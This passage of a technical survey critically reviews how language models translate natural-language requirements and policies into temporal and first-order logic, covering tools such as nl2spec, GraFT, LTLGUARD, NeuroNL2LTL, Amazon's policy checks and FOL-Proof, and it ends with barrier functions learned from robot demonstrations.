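The explanation that accompanies the example shows that Cosler and colleagues meant G to cover the whole sentence. It is less clear whether their software misread the string. They cite whitemech's *LTLf2DFA* as their parser, but its introduction gives no precedence rules, and its sample formula, G(a -> X b), uses brackets to mark what G covers. The other example in the instructions, which translates "every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as "G r -> F g", has the same problem. At the very least, the instructions taught the model a notation that a standard parser would misread.

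### Thirty-six hard sentences

The nl2spec tool divides a translation into pieces that a user can correct:

1. The user enters a sentence, and the model returns a formula together with "sub-translations", which pair parts of the sentence with parts of the formula.
2. The tool asks the model several times, displays the most frequent version of each piece, and uses its share of the votes as a confidence score.
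3. The user edits, adds or deletes sub-translations.
4. The model tries again with the corrected pieces in its instructions.

For example, the model turned "whenever a holds, b holds as well" into G(a ∧ b), which requires a and b to always hold. Changing the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b" produced the right formula, G(a → b).

For a test set, Cosler and colleagues asked five experts for sentences they thought would be difficult for a neural network to translate, and got 36. Using Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, their tool translated 16 of them (44.4 per cent) correctly without help. An older method that matches sentences to fixed patterns translated one. When the instructions contained four examples from the same set, the tool's score rose to 21 (58.3 per cent). But those four sentences stayed in the test, and the tool had previously failed on three of them. If it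 now got all four right, they would account for three of the five additional correct translations, and its score on the other 32 sentences would have risen from 15 to 17.

After at most three rounds of corrections per sentence, the score was 31 out of 36, or 86.1 per cent. Cosler and colleagues apparently made these corrections themselves, and they knew which formula each expert had in mind. Users who do not know the correct formula would probably do worse, especially if they approve wrong formulas as readily as the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did.

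At least nine of the sentences are ambiguous, and only the expert's reading counted as correct. One of them is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The expert meant that b holds now or at the next step, G(a → (b ∨ X b)), while the tool's translation required b exactly two steps later. Many readers would probably choose a third meaning, that b holds at both of the next two steps.

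Both ways of grouping another example, "a holds until b holds or always a holds", mean the same thing, although Cosler and colleagues treat it as ambiguous. The formulas (a U b) ∨ G a and a U (b ∨ G a) allow exactly the same runs, because if a holds up to some point and always from there on, it always holds.

Some of the references are doubtful too. Five sentences remained unsolved after three rounds, and the printed reference formulas for three of them do not seem to fit:

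- "a releases b" normally means that b has to hold up to and including the moment when a becomes true, or forever if a never does. The reference, (b U (b ∧ ¬a)) ∨ G b, is already satisfied if b holds without a at the first step, whatever happens later.
- "not a holds at most two timestamps" has the reference ¬G¬(a ∧ X a), which only requires a to hold twice in a row at some point.
- A sentence about "two timestamps to recover" has that same reference, and its English is so garbled that later researchers could not work out what it meant.

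A translator who understood every sentence perfectly might therefore still lose three points out of 36, or about 8 per cent.

### Placeholders and grammar rules

A model that has learned to translate commands for robots may fail on sentences about email, even if the logic is the same. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by removing the subject matter before translation. GPT-3 replaces the phrases that stand for propositions with placeholders, a step known as lifting. A smaller model, T5, then translates the lifted sentence, and the program puts the original terms back. In a simplified version of the paper's example, "If a response is created in Slack, a response in Asana shall be observed instantly" becomes "If prop_1, then prop_2 shall be observed instantly", which is translated as G(prop_1 → prop_2).

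To create the many training examples T5 needed, a program generated random STL formulas, GPT-3 described them in English, and people corrected the results. In an improved version, GPT-3 translated its English back into a formula before anyone checked it, which filtered out many absurd rules. Annotators could then correct about 120 pairs an hour instead of 80. The process produced about 15,000 pairs and took around 150 hours of work. Chen and colleagues added 13,000 pairs from older collections. Training on GPT-3's uncorrected pairs lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

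The best model correctly translated 97.5 per cent of the lifted test sentences made with GPT-3's help and 90.1 per cent of those written by volunteers. A translation counted as correct only if the whole formula was right. On full sentences, where the propositions also had to be identified, accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent on three collections, about circuits, robot navigation and office email. GPT-3 alone reached 38 to 59 per cent on these collections, and GPT-4 reached 62 to 87 per cent in a quick test on 100 sentences from each.

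The lifting step introduces its own errors, because a language model that rewrites a sentence with placeholders may also reword the rest. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o dropping the word "eventually". The paper's method, GraFT, leaves the sentence unchanged and uses a model called BERT to give every word a number, which is 0 if the word belongs to no proposition and otherwise the number of its proposition. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the words "asset" and "it" get the same number, so GraFT also handles pronouns.

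GraFT's other innovation restricts the translation itself. T5 writes a formula one token (a word or symbol) at a time and normally chooses from over 32,000. At any given point, the grammar of temporal logic permits at most 20. If z(v) is the model's raw score for token v, and V is the set of tokens that the grammar permits next, GraFT gives each permitted token y the probability

p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum over all v in V,

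and every other token the probability zero. Suppose the model gives "and" 40 per cent, "until" 35 per cent, and the remaining 25 per cent to tokens that can't come next. With the restriction, "and" gets 53 per cent and "until" 47 per cent. If "until" was right, the model still prefers the wrong operator. The restriction guarantees a grammatical formula, but both formulas in the methane alarm example are grammatical.

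English and colleagues also apply the restriction during training, so that the model learns only to distinguish between permitted tokens. They prove that this never increases the training loss, the penalty for giving the right token a low probability. Part of any reduction is automatic, because removing impossible tokens lowers the loss even if the model has learned nothing. The accuracy figures are better evidence, and come from tests on 1,000 sentences from each of three collections of robot commands.

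| Collection | Sentences | Different formulas | GraFT, 500 training examples | GraFT, 2,000 training examples | GraFT, trained only on the other two collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 2,130 | 39 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 63.2% |
| GLTL | 11,153 | 188 | 91.5% | 99.8% | 41.1% |
| Navigation | 7,079 | 142 | 85.0% | 99.1% | 21.2% |

The figures in the third column help explain these results. In CW, an average of 55 sentences share each formula, so a model could score well by recognising which of 39 known formulas a sentence matches. A typical command is "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room", or F(red_room ∧ F green_room). When GraFT translated commands from a collection it had not trained on, its accuracy fell 37 to 78 points below its best result. NL2TL did even worse in the same test, scoring 14.6 per cent on the navigation commands. An engineer writing rules for a new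 machine faces the same problem, or a harder one, because all three collections consist of instructions to robots.

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Companies may not want to send confidential requirements to an outside service. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, therefore used small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, that run on a company's own computers. Their system works in five steps:

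1. It searches a library of 137 translated sentences for those most similar to the new one, and adds them to the model's instructions.
2. It restricts the model's output to the grammar of LTL, much as GraFT does.
3. A parser checks the formula and returns any error message to the model, which tries again.
4. A satisfiability checker tests whether all the formulas together contradict each other.
5. If they do, the system shows the engineer a small set of conflicting rules and also asks the model to resolve the conflict.

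Andresel and colleagues switched the components on one by one for 70 sentences. The table below shows the percentage of valid formulas before each slash and the percentage equivalent to the reference after it.

| Model | Model alone | Grammar in the instructions, restricted output | The same, plus similar examples | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 95.7 / 68.5 | 97.1 / 50.0 | 95.7 / 75.7 | 98.5 / 74.2 |
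| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 51.4 / 31.4 | 85.7 / 27.1 | 92.8 / 67.1 | 92.8 / 57.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 10.0 / 7.1 | 15.7 / 5.7 | 87.1 / 38.5 | 92.8 / 38.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, 4B | 47.1 / 24.2 | 55.7 / 15.7 | 90.0 / 60.0 | 92.8 / 35.7 |

With the grammar rules, all four models wrote more valid formulas but fewer correct ones. Restricting the output probably did not cause the drop in correct formulas, because including the grammar in the instructions without restricting the output lowered correctness even more. Similar examples greatly helped every model. Qwen2.5 did best, at 78.6 per cent, when the system used everything except the grammar in the instructions.

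With the full system, almost 93 per cent of Phi-3-mini's formulas were syntactically valid, but about six in ten of those were wrong. Someone who built a shield from the wrong ones would see no error message.

The contradiction check finds some translation errors, though not always for the right reason. Andresel and colleagues tested it with three requirements that can't all be true: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The system translated them correctly and reported the conflict. When they changed "requests will not be granted" to "no request shall be granted", the model wrote G ¬request, which means that nobody ever makes a request. The checker again reported a conflict, but between the wrong pair of requirements. With "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined them with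 "or" instead of "and". The check would find nothing wrong with that combination because it is easy to satisfy.

Small changes in wording had similar effects elsewhere. Without the extra components, Qwen2.5 translated "every request is eventually granted" correctly, but translated a sentence of the same form about orders and shipping as GF shipped. That formula requires shipments to keep happening forever, even if nobody orders anything. Qwen2.5 made the same mistake with two other sentences of this form, so agreement between answers would not have revealed it.

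Andresel and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5 on the 36 sentences from nl2spec. They noticed that 15 of those sentences had the same structure as an example in their library, and reported results with and without the overlap.

| Scoring | Overlapping examples kept | Overlapping examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's reading counts | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Other plausible readings count too | 77.8% | 63.9% |

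The four results differ by up to 28 points, even though the model and the sentences are the same. In the lowest, Qwen2.5 translates only two more sentences correctly than Codex did in 2023, although Qwen2.5 is a much smaller model.

The library also affects how the model interprets ambiguous sentences. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" could refer to moments when neither a nor b holds, or to moments when they don't both hold. When the library contained a near-identical example, the model adopted that example's reading, but it chose the other reading without that example. When Andresel and colleagues changed the stored formula, the translation changed too. A company could use this to decide once how such sentences should be understood, but whoever maintains the library can then influence the translation of rules they have never seen.

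### Language models as judges

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta et al., 2026) tests newer models on a harder logic, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), and its extension ATL*. These logics describe what groups of agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe means that the agents in group A have a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the other agents do. If A is the controller and the other agents are the environment, the synthesis algorithm for a shield has to determine whether this formula is true.

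Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences and their formulas, and three reviewers checked them. Many of the sentences contain constructions that are hard to translate. One describes a drone that can guarantee its eventual return to base and ends with "and the rover can too", so the translator has to work out what the rover can do. Aruta and colleagues used 765 sentences for training and 218 for the final test.

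| Model | Without examples | With a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-Coder, 7B, as released | 29.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen-Coder, 7B, after training on this task | 83.9% | 84.4% |

The top three results are too close to rank. With only 218 sentences, a score could easily be off by 5 or 6 points. A model small enough to run on a company's own computers did about as well as GPT-5.4 after training on fewer than 800 sentences and paraphrases of them. But the same two experts wrote its training sentences, so the result does not show how it would handle other people's requirements.

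In this study, the model also had to invent names for the propositions. If the reference uses "discharged" and the model writes "patient_discharged", the formulas differ as strings, and an equivalence checker would treat the names as unrelated. Aruta and colleagues therefore passed all answers that were not exact matches to a second language model, which judged whether they preserved the meaning of the reference. GPT-5.4 without examples got only 21.3 per cent by exact match, and the other 48 points of its score came from answers the judge accepted.

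To test whether such judges are reliable, they had two experts label 599 translations and compared six models' judgments with the 598 labels on which the experts agreed. Kappa, in the table below, measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
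| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher. Still, scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. GPT-5.4's translations scored 85.6 per cent when Llama judged them and 63.4 per cent when GPT-5.4 judged them itself.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mostly objected to renamed propositions, which their instructions told them to accept. Aruta and colleagues conclude that models that translate better are worse judges. That conclusion seems too strong given that they tested six judges with one set of instructions, especially since Gemma, an older and fairly small model, did about as badly as GPT-5.4. Different instructions might well remove much of the gap.

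Llama, the judge behind the main results, sometimes accepts wrong formulas, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones. Among the expert-labelled translations that Llama accepted and both GPT judges rejected, the experts found 160 correct and 26 wrong. Such errors hardly matter for a leaderboard, but for a shield, a strict judge may be the better choice, even if it sends too many formulas back to a person.

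Ambiguous sentences remained difficult. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" might mean that each rover can do this alone, or that they can do it together. A translation of such a sentence had to provide both readings. GPT-5.4 provided both for 68 per cent of 31 ambiguous sentences, and the trained Qwen-Coder for 63 per cent. Both models scored above 80 per cent on the other sentences.

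### Why the scores differ so much

Scores are highest on collections where thousands of sentences share a few dozen or a few hundred formulas and the model trained on the same collection. They are lowest on sentences that experts chose because they expected software to fail on them. The nl2spec method scored 44 per cent on the experts' sentences with Codex, but 68 to 79 per cent on the three collections of robot commands when English and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini. The newer model may account for part of the gap, but GraFT's sharp drop on unfamiliar commands suggests that the choice of sentences matters at least as much.

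Scores also depend on where the English comes from. Chen and colleagues' model scored 7 points lower on sentences written by people than on sentences GPT-3 had drafted from formulas. Sentences drafted from a formula tend to follow its structure, while people leave things out. Requirements in real documents leave out even more, and when a model has to choose the propositions from context, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports 8.3 per cent for GPT-4o without examples and 6.8 per cent for NL2TL.

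Scores from small test sets are very noisy. With 36 sentences, a measured score of 50 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 33 to 67 per cent.

Results for recent general-purpose models are scarce. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in any of these tests, and its successors may do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* tested six models on LTL, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model translated 15 requirements from real software documents five times. Three of the requirements were easy and eight were hard or very hard. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any that fitted the requirement, even if it differed from their own version. They conclude that such models are becoming useful assistants for partly automated work, without special training. This is encouraging, but with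 only 15 requirements, each one accounts for almost 7 percentage points of a model's score.

Even the best score on the strategic sentences would be too low for unsupervised use, because a specification usually contains several rules and all of them must be right. If a model translates 85.6 per cent of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-rule specification right only about 21 per cent of the time. To get the whole specification right 90 per cent of the time, it would have to translate about 99 per cent of sentences correctly.

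## Tests on requirements in context and on policy documents

In most translation benchmarks, the propositions in each sentence are already named or easy to spot. Someone who writes rules for a real building or airline starts with a list of what the system can measure and a document, written for people, that may contain hundreds of rules. The translator also has to decide which measurable thing each phrase refers to, fill in what the text leaves unsaid, and make the rules fit together.

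### A rule about a door

Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026), in *VERIFY*, present a large collection of requirements paired with LTL formulas. Quansah and colleagues' slides introduce it with a rule for a building. If any exterior door opens after 10 p.m., the security lights should turn on immediately and stay on until someone closes the door. The slides pair this rule with the formula

G((t > 22:00 ∧ door_open) → (lights_on U ¬door_open)).

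The formula has the right logical structure, except that it requires the door to close eventually. But the proposition "t > 22:00" is wrong if t is ordinary clock time, because times after midnight, such as 00:30, are not greater than 22:00. The rule therefore doesn't apply from midnight until 10 p.m., so it doesn't require any light when a burglar comes at 2 a.m. Even with this error, the formula parses and is satisfiable and non-trivial. Adding "or t < 06:00" would repair it, but someone has to choose that time because the English requirement doesn't specify when the night ends.

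A translation can also have the right structure but entirely the wrong propositions. *NeuroNL2LTL* gives the example of a car whose sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle. The correct formula is G(obstacle → F calibrated). The formula G(lane_departure → F override_requested) has the same structure, but it requires the driver to ask for an override after every lane departure.

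### Separate scores for grounding

In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) built VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores grounding and logical structure separately. They turned the 36 expert sentences from nl2spec and seven of their own into templates and filled them with random actions and objects from three settings. To ground a sentence in the warehouse setting, for example, a model has to recognise that "the glass for alcoholic beverage" is the object wine_glass and that a "long chair" is a bench. The table shows the best result for each step.

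| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single proposition grounded correctly | 82% | 70% | 34% |
| All propositions in a sentence grounded correctly | 69% | 51% | 13% |
| Reported accuracy for the whole chain | 54% | 60% | 46% |

NL2TL's translation model got the perfect scores for structure, but it had probably trained on sentences from the same 43 templates. The nl2spec method, using GPT-4.1-mini without such training, got 88 to 92 per cent of the structures right. The grounding tests used only small or old models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini), and newer ones may well do better on them.

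The figures in the last row conflict, because 46 per cent of the warehouse formulas can't be right if only 13 per cent of sentences had all their propositions grounded correctly. Eight of the nine figures that English and colleagues report for the whole chain are identical to those from another test, in which a formula must hold on one example run and fail on another. A formula with a wrong proposition can pass that test. Suppose the rule is that the robot always delivers the bench, waits or looks for a wine glass. If the robot only waits in the first run and does none of these things in the second, a formula with "cup" instead of "wine glass" can still hold on the first and fail on the second, as the test requires. The true accuracy of the whole chain is therefore probably lower than reported. *GinSign* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, reports separate scores for logical equivalence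 with and without grounding.

### Training on feedback from a checker

NeuroNL2LTL gives the translator a definition of every proposition along with the requirement. It works in four steps:

1. A language model with 3 billion parameters rewrites the requirement in a restricted English called Intermediate Technical Language. For the sensor rule, this would be "always, if obstacle, then eventually, calibrated".
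2. A parser converts the restricted English into LTL by fixed rules.
3. A checker tests whether the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial.
4. If parsing or checking fails, a repair program tries small edits, such as adding a bracket or changing "eventual" to "eventually". If these don't help, a neural network tries to correct the sentence's structure. The system rejects whatever still fails.

Using the intermediate language raised the share of correct formulas to 27.8 per cent, from 16.7 per cent when the model wrote LTL directly. But the conversion rules as printed are ambiguous, because they turn both G(p ∧ q) and (G p) ∧ q into "always, p and q". The software presumably uses brackets, since the repair step looks for unbalanced ones. That step accepts the first edit that parses, which may not restore the intended meaning. Of the repaired outputs, 18.4 per cent were correct, compared with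 29.1 per cent of those that needed no repair.

After ordinary training on examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning with a reward from the checker:

R = α·(1 if the output parses) + β·(1 if the formula is satisfiable and non-trivial) − γ·(number of repair edits).

The model produces several versions for each requirement, and training makes the versions with higher rewards more likely. The reward does not measure whether the formula matches the requirement's meaning, so a model that answered "always, p" to every requirement would get the full reward. Yet this training raised the share of correct formulas from 18.2 to 27.8 per cent. More outputs passed the checks, but that explains only about 3 of the 9.6 points if the additional outputs were correct as often as the others.

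In the final test, 93.7 per cent of outputs were well-formed, 86.2 per cent passed every check, and 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the reference formula. The paper's tables give different failure rates for the checks (about 14 and 20 per cent), but on either figure only about a third of the formulas that passed were correct. The developers examined 100 of the wrong ones by hand. In 41, an operator covered the wrong part of the formula, and in 28 the model had confused "until" with a similar operator. In another 26, a proposition was wrong, missing or invented, or the model had misread the definitions.

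The general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) failed mainly on the propositions, often using names that did not match the definitions or inventing new ones. Given five examples, they got between 12.9 and 15.4 per cent right. All three models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about models available in 2026.

### How good are the reference formulas?

NeuroNL2LTL takes its test requirements from the VERIFY dataset. According to a description on AlphaNeural, a program first enumerated LTL formulas, rules then turned them into the intermediate language, and the dataset pairs each formula with a "translation" into ordinary language. Some of the formulas have operators nested more than 13 levels deep. If the English is unclear about what an operator covers, no translator can recover the original brackets, and some of the 41 errors of this kind may have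 arisen that way. If a model handled the hours after midnight correctly in the rule about the door, a comparison with the formula on the slide would count that as an error.

Other collections have similar problems. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English into a version of LTL for finite runs, removed 48 per cent of the data in existing benchmarks because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. The system then scored 96.4 and 100 per cent on the two most strictly filtered sets. On driving law, its main limitation was the vocabulary of propositions, which filtering a benchmark doesn't fix.

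NeuroNL2LTL's 27.8 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how often such a system would satisfy an engineer. The true rate could be considerably higher, or it could be lower if real requirements omit more than VERIFY's English does.

### Fifteen requirements from real documents

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* avoids machine-written English by taking its 15 requirements from seven public specification documents. From each model's five attempts at a requirement, the researchers estimated pass@k, the chance of at least one correct formula in k attempts. If c out of n attempts were correct, the estimate is

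pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct formula in five attempts, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

Averaged over the six models, pass@1 ranged from 1.00 to 0.17, and the researchers' own ratings of difficulty did not predict it well.

| Requirement | Rated difficulty | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: after a failed set-up, keep trying until one of several stopping conditions | Hard | 1.00 | 1.00 |
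| 12: a rule with many propositions | Hard | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 8: only the user who started a call can talk, others can only listen | Hard | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 6: manual override is allowed except in two conditions, EMCON and HERO | Medium | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Requirement 10 is long, but each phrase corresponds to a piece of the formula. For requirement 6, GPT-5 mini wrote a formula of the form

G((automatic ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override_permitted).

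When EMCON applies, the left-hand side is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system permits an override. The formula requires the system to permit overrides when there is no reason to forbid them, but never forbids them when it should. A correct version has to include something like G((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬override_permitted). The models often made this mistake, and four of the six never produced a correct formula in five attempts. For requirement 8, many formulas covered either the person who may talk or the people who may only listen, but not both.

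The two requirements on which the models did worst are both about permission. LTL has no operator for "may", so the translator has to work out what the permission forbids everyone else to do, or forbids at other times. This is worrying for runtime enforcement because a shield can only forbid actions, and these are the sort of rules people would want it to enforce.

GPT-5.2 did best on the first attempt, with 83 per cent correct, and GPT-5 mini did worst, with 63 per cent. With five attempts, each of the six models produced a correct formula for either 87 or 93 per cent of the requirements.

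The models also had to invent their own propositions, and often did it badly. Some defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate propositions. A synthesis algorithm treats these as unrelated symbols that can both be true at once. In a specification with many rules, one rule might use the first symbol and another the second, with nothing connecting them. A test on isolated requirements can't measure how often this would happen.

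The human judges may also have missed an error. One formula the paper shows for requirement 1, written by GPT-5.2, is (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. It has no G, so it applies only to the first step, yet the researchers counted all 30 formulas for this requirement as correct. Perhaps the requirement concerns only the start of a run, or the paper shows only part of the formula. Otherwise, both the model and the judges overlooked a missing G, which is the most common error people make when writing LTL.

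### Amazon's checks on policy documents

In a policy document, a rule on page 2 may have an exception on page 9. Amazon Web Services sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that compares a chatbot's answers with such a document. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. The rules relate only the facts of a single case, such as a customer's age and the price, so they are not temporal.

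1. A language model reads the document piece by piece and writes variables and logical rules for each piece.
2. The software merges variables with similar descriptions and combines all the rules.
3. People can inspect the rules in structured English, try them on examples and correct them.
4. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
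5. A solver checks whether the three translations agree and whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules. If both are true, the service approves the answer as valid.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park where a visitor over 65 has $35.40 to spend in the low season. The regular senior price is $35.75, and two Claude models accepted the answer that the money is not enough. But the visitor can buy credit at 60 cents per dollar. Using credit reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to $35.34, so the solver does not approve the answer.

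This result depends on a choice in the formalization. The policy imposes a 10 per cent tax on "the final expense", and the calculation applies it to the $32.13 the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the $38.13 admission fee instead, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot's answer would be right. The solver does the arithmetic correctly under either reading, but only the park can decide which reading is correct.

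### What 99 per cent soundness means

An and colleagues claim a soundness of over 99 per cent, using their own definition:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions with answers, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. It approved 179 answers, and 10 of these approvals were wrong. Its soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, was therefore 99.4 per cent. But a service that never approved anything would score 100 per cent on this measure. Of the answers the service approved, 5.6 per cent were wrong, or about one in 18. An and colleagues chose their definition because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. That makes sense for a company with thousands of requests a day, but a passenger who reads an approved answer about a refund would care more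 about how often approved answers are wrong.

The service approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers, or 15 per cent. The other 85 per cent got another verdict, such as "ambiguous" or "possible but not certain", and would need to be revised or passed to a human. Three language models that voted without formal logic approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Their soundness was 98.2 per cent, and 7.6 per cent of their approvals were wrong. Most of the formal service's lead in soundness therefore comes from approving less than half as many answers.

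Nobody had corrected the rules in this test. In a smaller test, with 62 cases about the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of corrections reduced the wrong approvals from two to none and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent. About a third of these cases had not been used to make the corrections. One correction concerned passengers who did not board a flight that operated. Under a general rule at the start of the document, they get no refund, but a later passage grants one to passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The software had formalized both rules without linking them, so they contradicted each other for passengers who were refused boarding. Another passage offers a refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it.

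This kind of review takes longer as documents grow. The software produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. At two minutes per rule, a reviewer would need about 49 hours, not including time to check how the rules interact.

Most of the researchers work for Amazon Web Services. Their extended version of the test questions is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. The researchers made the wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

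### Detecting a bad translation without a reference

In practice, nobody has a reference formula to check a new translation against. One substitute is to translate the text several times and trust the result only if the translations agree. Amazon's service made 27 wrong approvals with a single translation and 10 when it required three to agree. But correct approvals also fell, from 317 to 169, so the requirement removed 63 per cent of the wrong approvals and 47 per cent of the correct ones. This is only somewhat better than discarding approvals at random.

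Agreement between attempts has to be judged by what the formulas mean, which a solver can check. The study of 15 requirements compared the form of the formulas instead. By that measure GPT-5.2, the most accurate model, was the least consistent, because it often wrote the same rule in different ways. NeuroSTAR compares its candidate formulas by meaning and uses the differences to guide the models towards a common formula. Neither kind of comparison helps when every attempt contains the same mistake, as often happened with the manual override.

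Generated test cases involve a person in the checking again. Amazon's software can use a solver to construct situations whose outcome under the formal rules is certain, and the user compares that outcome with the one the policy should give. A mismatch has to come from the rules, because no language model translated the situation. This resembles the suggestion that software should show reviewers runs that barely satisfy a specification. The user can find an error this way only if a test case exercises it, and the two runs per formula in VLTL-Bench evidently often didn't exercise the errors.

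Another way to check a formula is to translate it back into English. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested one version, in which a language model describes the formula in English and translates that description into a new formula, and a solver compares the two formulas. The paper used first-order logic, which can express "all" and "some" but has no operators for time. Because this check never uses the original sentence, it can pass a wrong formula. If the formula is easy to describe, the model describes the wrong rule accurately and gets the same formula back.

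Clark and Katz propose a check that involves no language model when it runs:

1. A hand-built grammar of English, the English Resource Grammar, analyses the sentence and produces its possible readings.
2. Fixed rules convert each reading into a formula.
3. A solver compares the language model's formula with each of these.
4. If one is equivalent, FOL-Proof certifies the translation. If the search was complete and none is equivalent, it rejects the translation. Otherwise, it abstains.

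They compared the methods on correct formulas and on copies with one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication. ProofWriter is an older reasoning benchmark, and LongFaithCheck is a set of longer sentences that Clark and Katz wrote to be difficult.

| Method | ProofWriter: correct accepted / altered rejected | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted / altered rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
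| Qwen2.5 (7B) as judge | 80.1% / 97.8% | 98.8% / 49.9% |
| Back-translation and solver | 90.3% / 22.0% | 0.9% / 98.8% |

On the longer sentences, the judge accepted half of the altered formulas, much like the human reviewers who approved faulty specifications. Back-translation rejected almost every formula for these sentences, because the models could rarely reproduce even a correct one. All the language models compared were small, so the table may understate how well judges perform in general.

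FOL-Proof's perfect scores also need some qualification. It abstained on 22 per cent of a larger set of correct ProofWriter formulas, so the comparison apparently included only sentences it could handle. Clark and Katz also prepared a set of conversion rules for each benchmark's conventions, with a language model's help, and an engineer would have to do the same for each new field.

When FOL-Proof checked translations produced by language models, it agreed with the benchmark labels in at least 99.7 per cent of cases. On LongFaithCheck it wrongly accepted 10 of 3,000, all because it certifies any reading the grammar allows. For example, "Some guard watches every door" can mean that one guard watches all the doors, or that every door has a guard, possibly a different one. FOL-Proof would certify a formula for either reading. If a safety rule was meant to require a single guard, the second formula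 would be too lax, and certification would not catch the error. Clark and Katz count such cases as genuine ambiguity.

Abstentions become a bigger problem when many rules must all pass. Clark and Katz let a reasoning program answer ProofWriter questions only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence involved. All its answers were correct, but it answered only about a quarter of the questions. With a long specification, a person would have to check every uncertified rule.

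## Robot experiments: constraints learned from demonstrations or taken from instructions

A translator needs a written sentence to translate, and many robot tasks don't have one. Roboticists have therefore tried to get rules from recordings of people doing the task safely, from remarks a user makes while the robot is moving, and from a language model's general knowledge. In some of these experiments, researchers could compare the resulting rules with something physical, such as the true position of an obstacle, instead of a reference formula.

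### Barrier functions from demonstrations

Engineers can often say directly where a robot must not be. For example, two aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart. But the distance alone makes a poor barrier function, because two aircraft just outside the limit and flying straight at each other may be unable to turn away in time. A valid barrier function also has to take their headings into account, so that some available control input satisfies the barrier condition in every state. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, proposed learning such a function from recordings of an expert:

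1. Record states x together with the inputs u that the expert chose there, all inside a given safe set.
2. Draw a small ball around each recorded state. Together, the balls form the region that the data cover.
3. Sample points y from a thin layer just outside this region, and label them unsafe.
4. Find the function h with the smallest norm (roughly, the smoothest one) that satisfies three constraints:

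- h(x) ≥ a at the recorded states, except those close to the layer;
- h(y) ≤ −b at the sampled points in the layer;
- ∇h(x)·f(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ c at all recorded states.

Here f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes, and a, b and c are positive margins. The constraint with the gradient is the barrier condition with a margin added. The expert's input shows that a suitable input exists. Robey and colleagues prove that if the points are dense enough, and h and its gradient change slowly enough between them, h is a valid control barrier function whose safe set lies inside the given one.

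Someone still has to supply the geometric safe set, an accurate model of the dynamics and a lot of data, even though nobody has to write h. The number of data points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Two aircraft moving in two dimensions have six state variables between them, so a full grid with ten points along each would have a million points. Demonstrations reduce the number needed by concentrating on the states that matter for the task.

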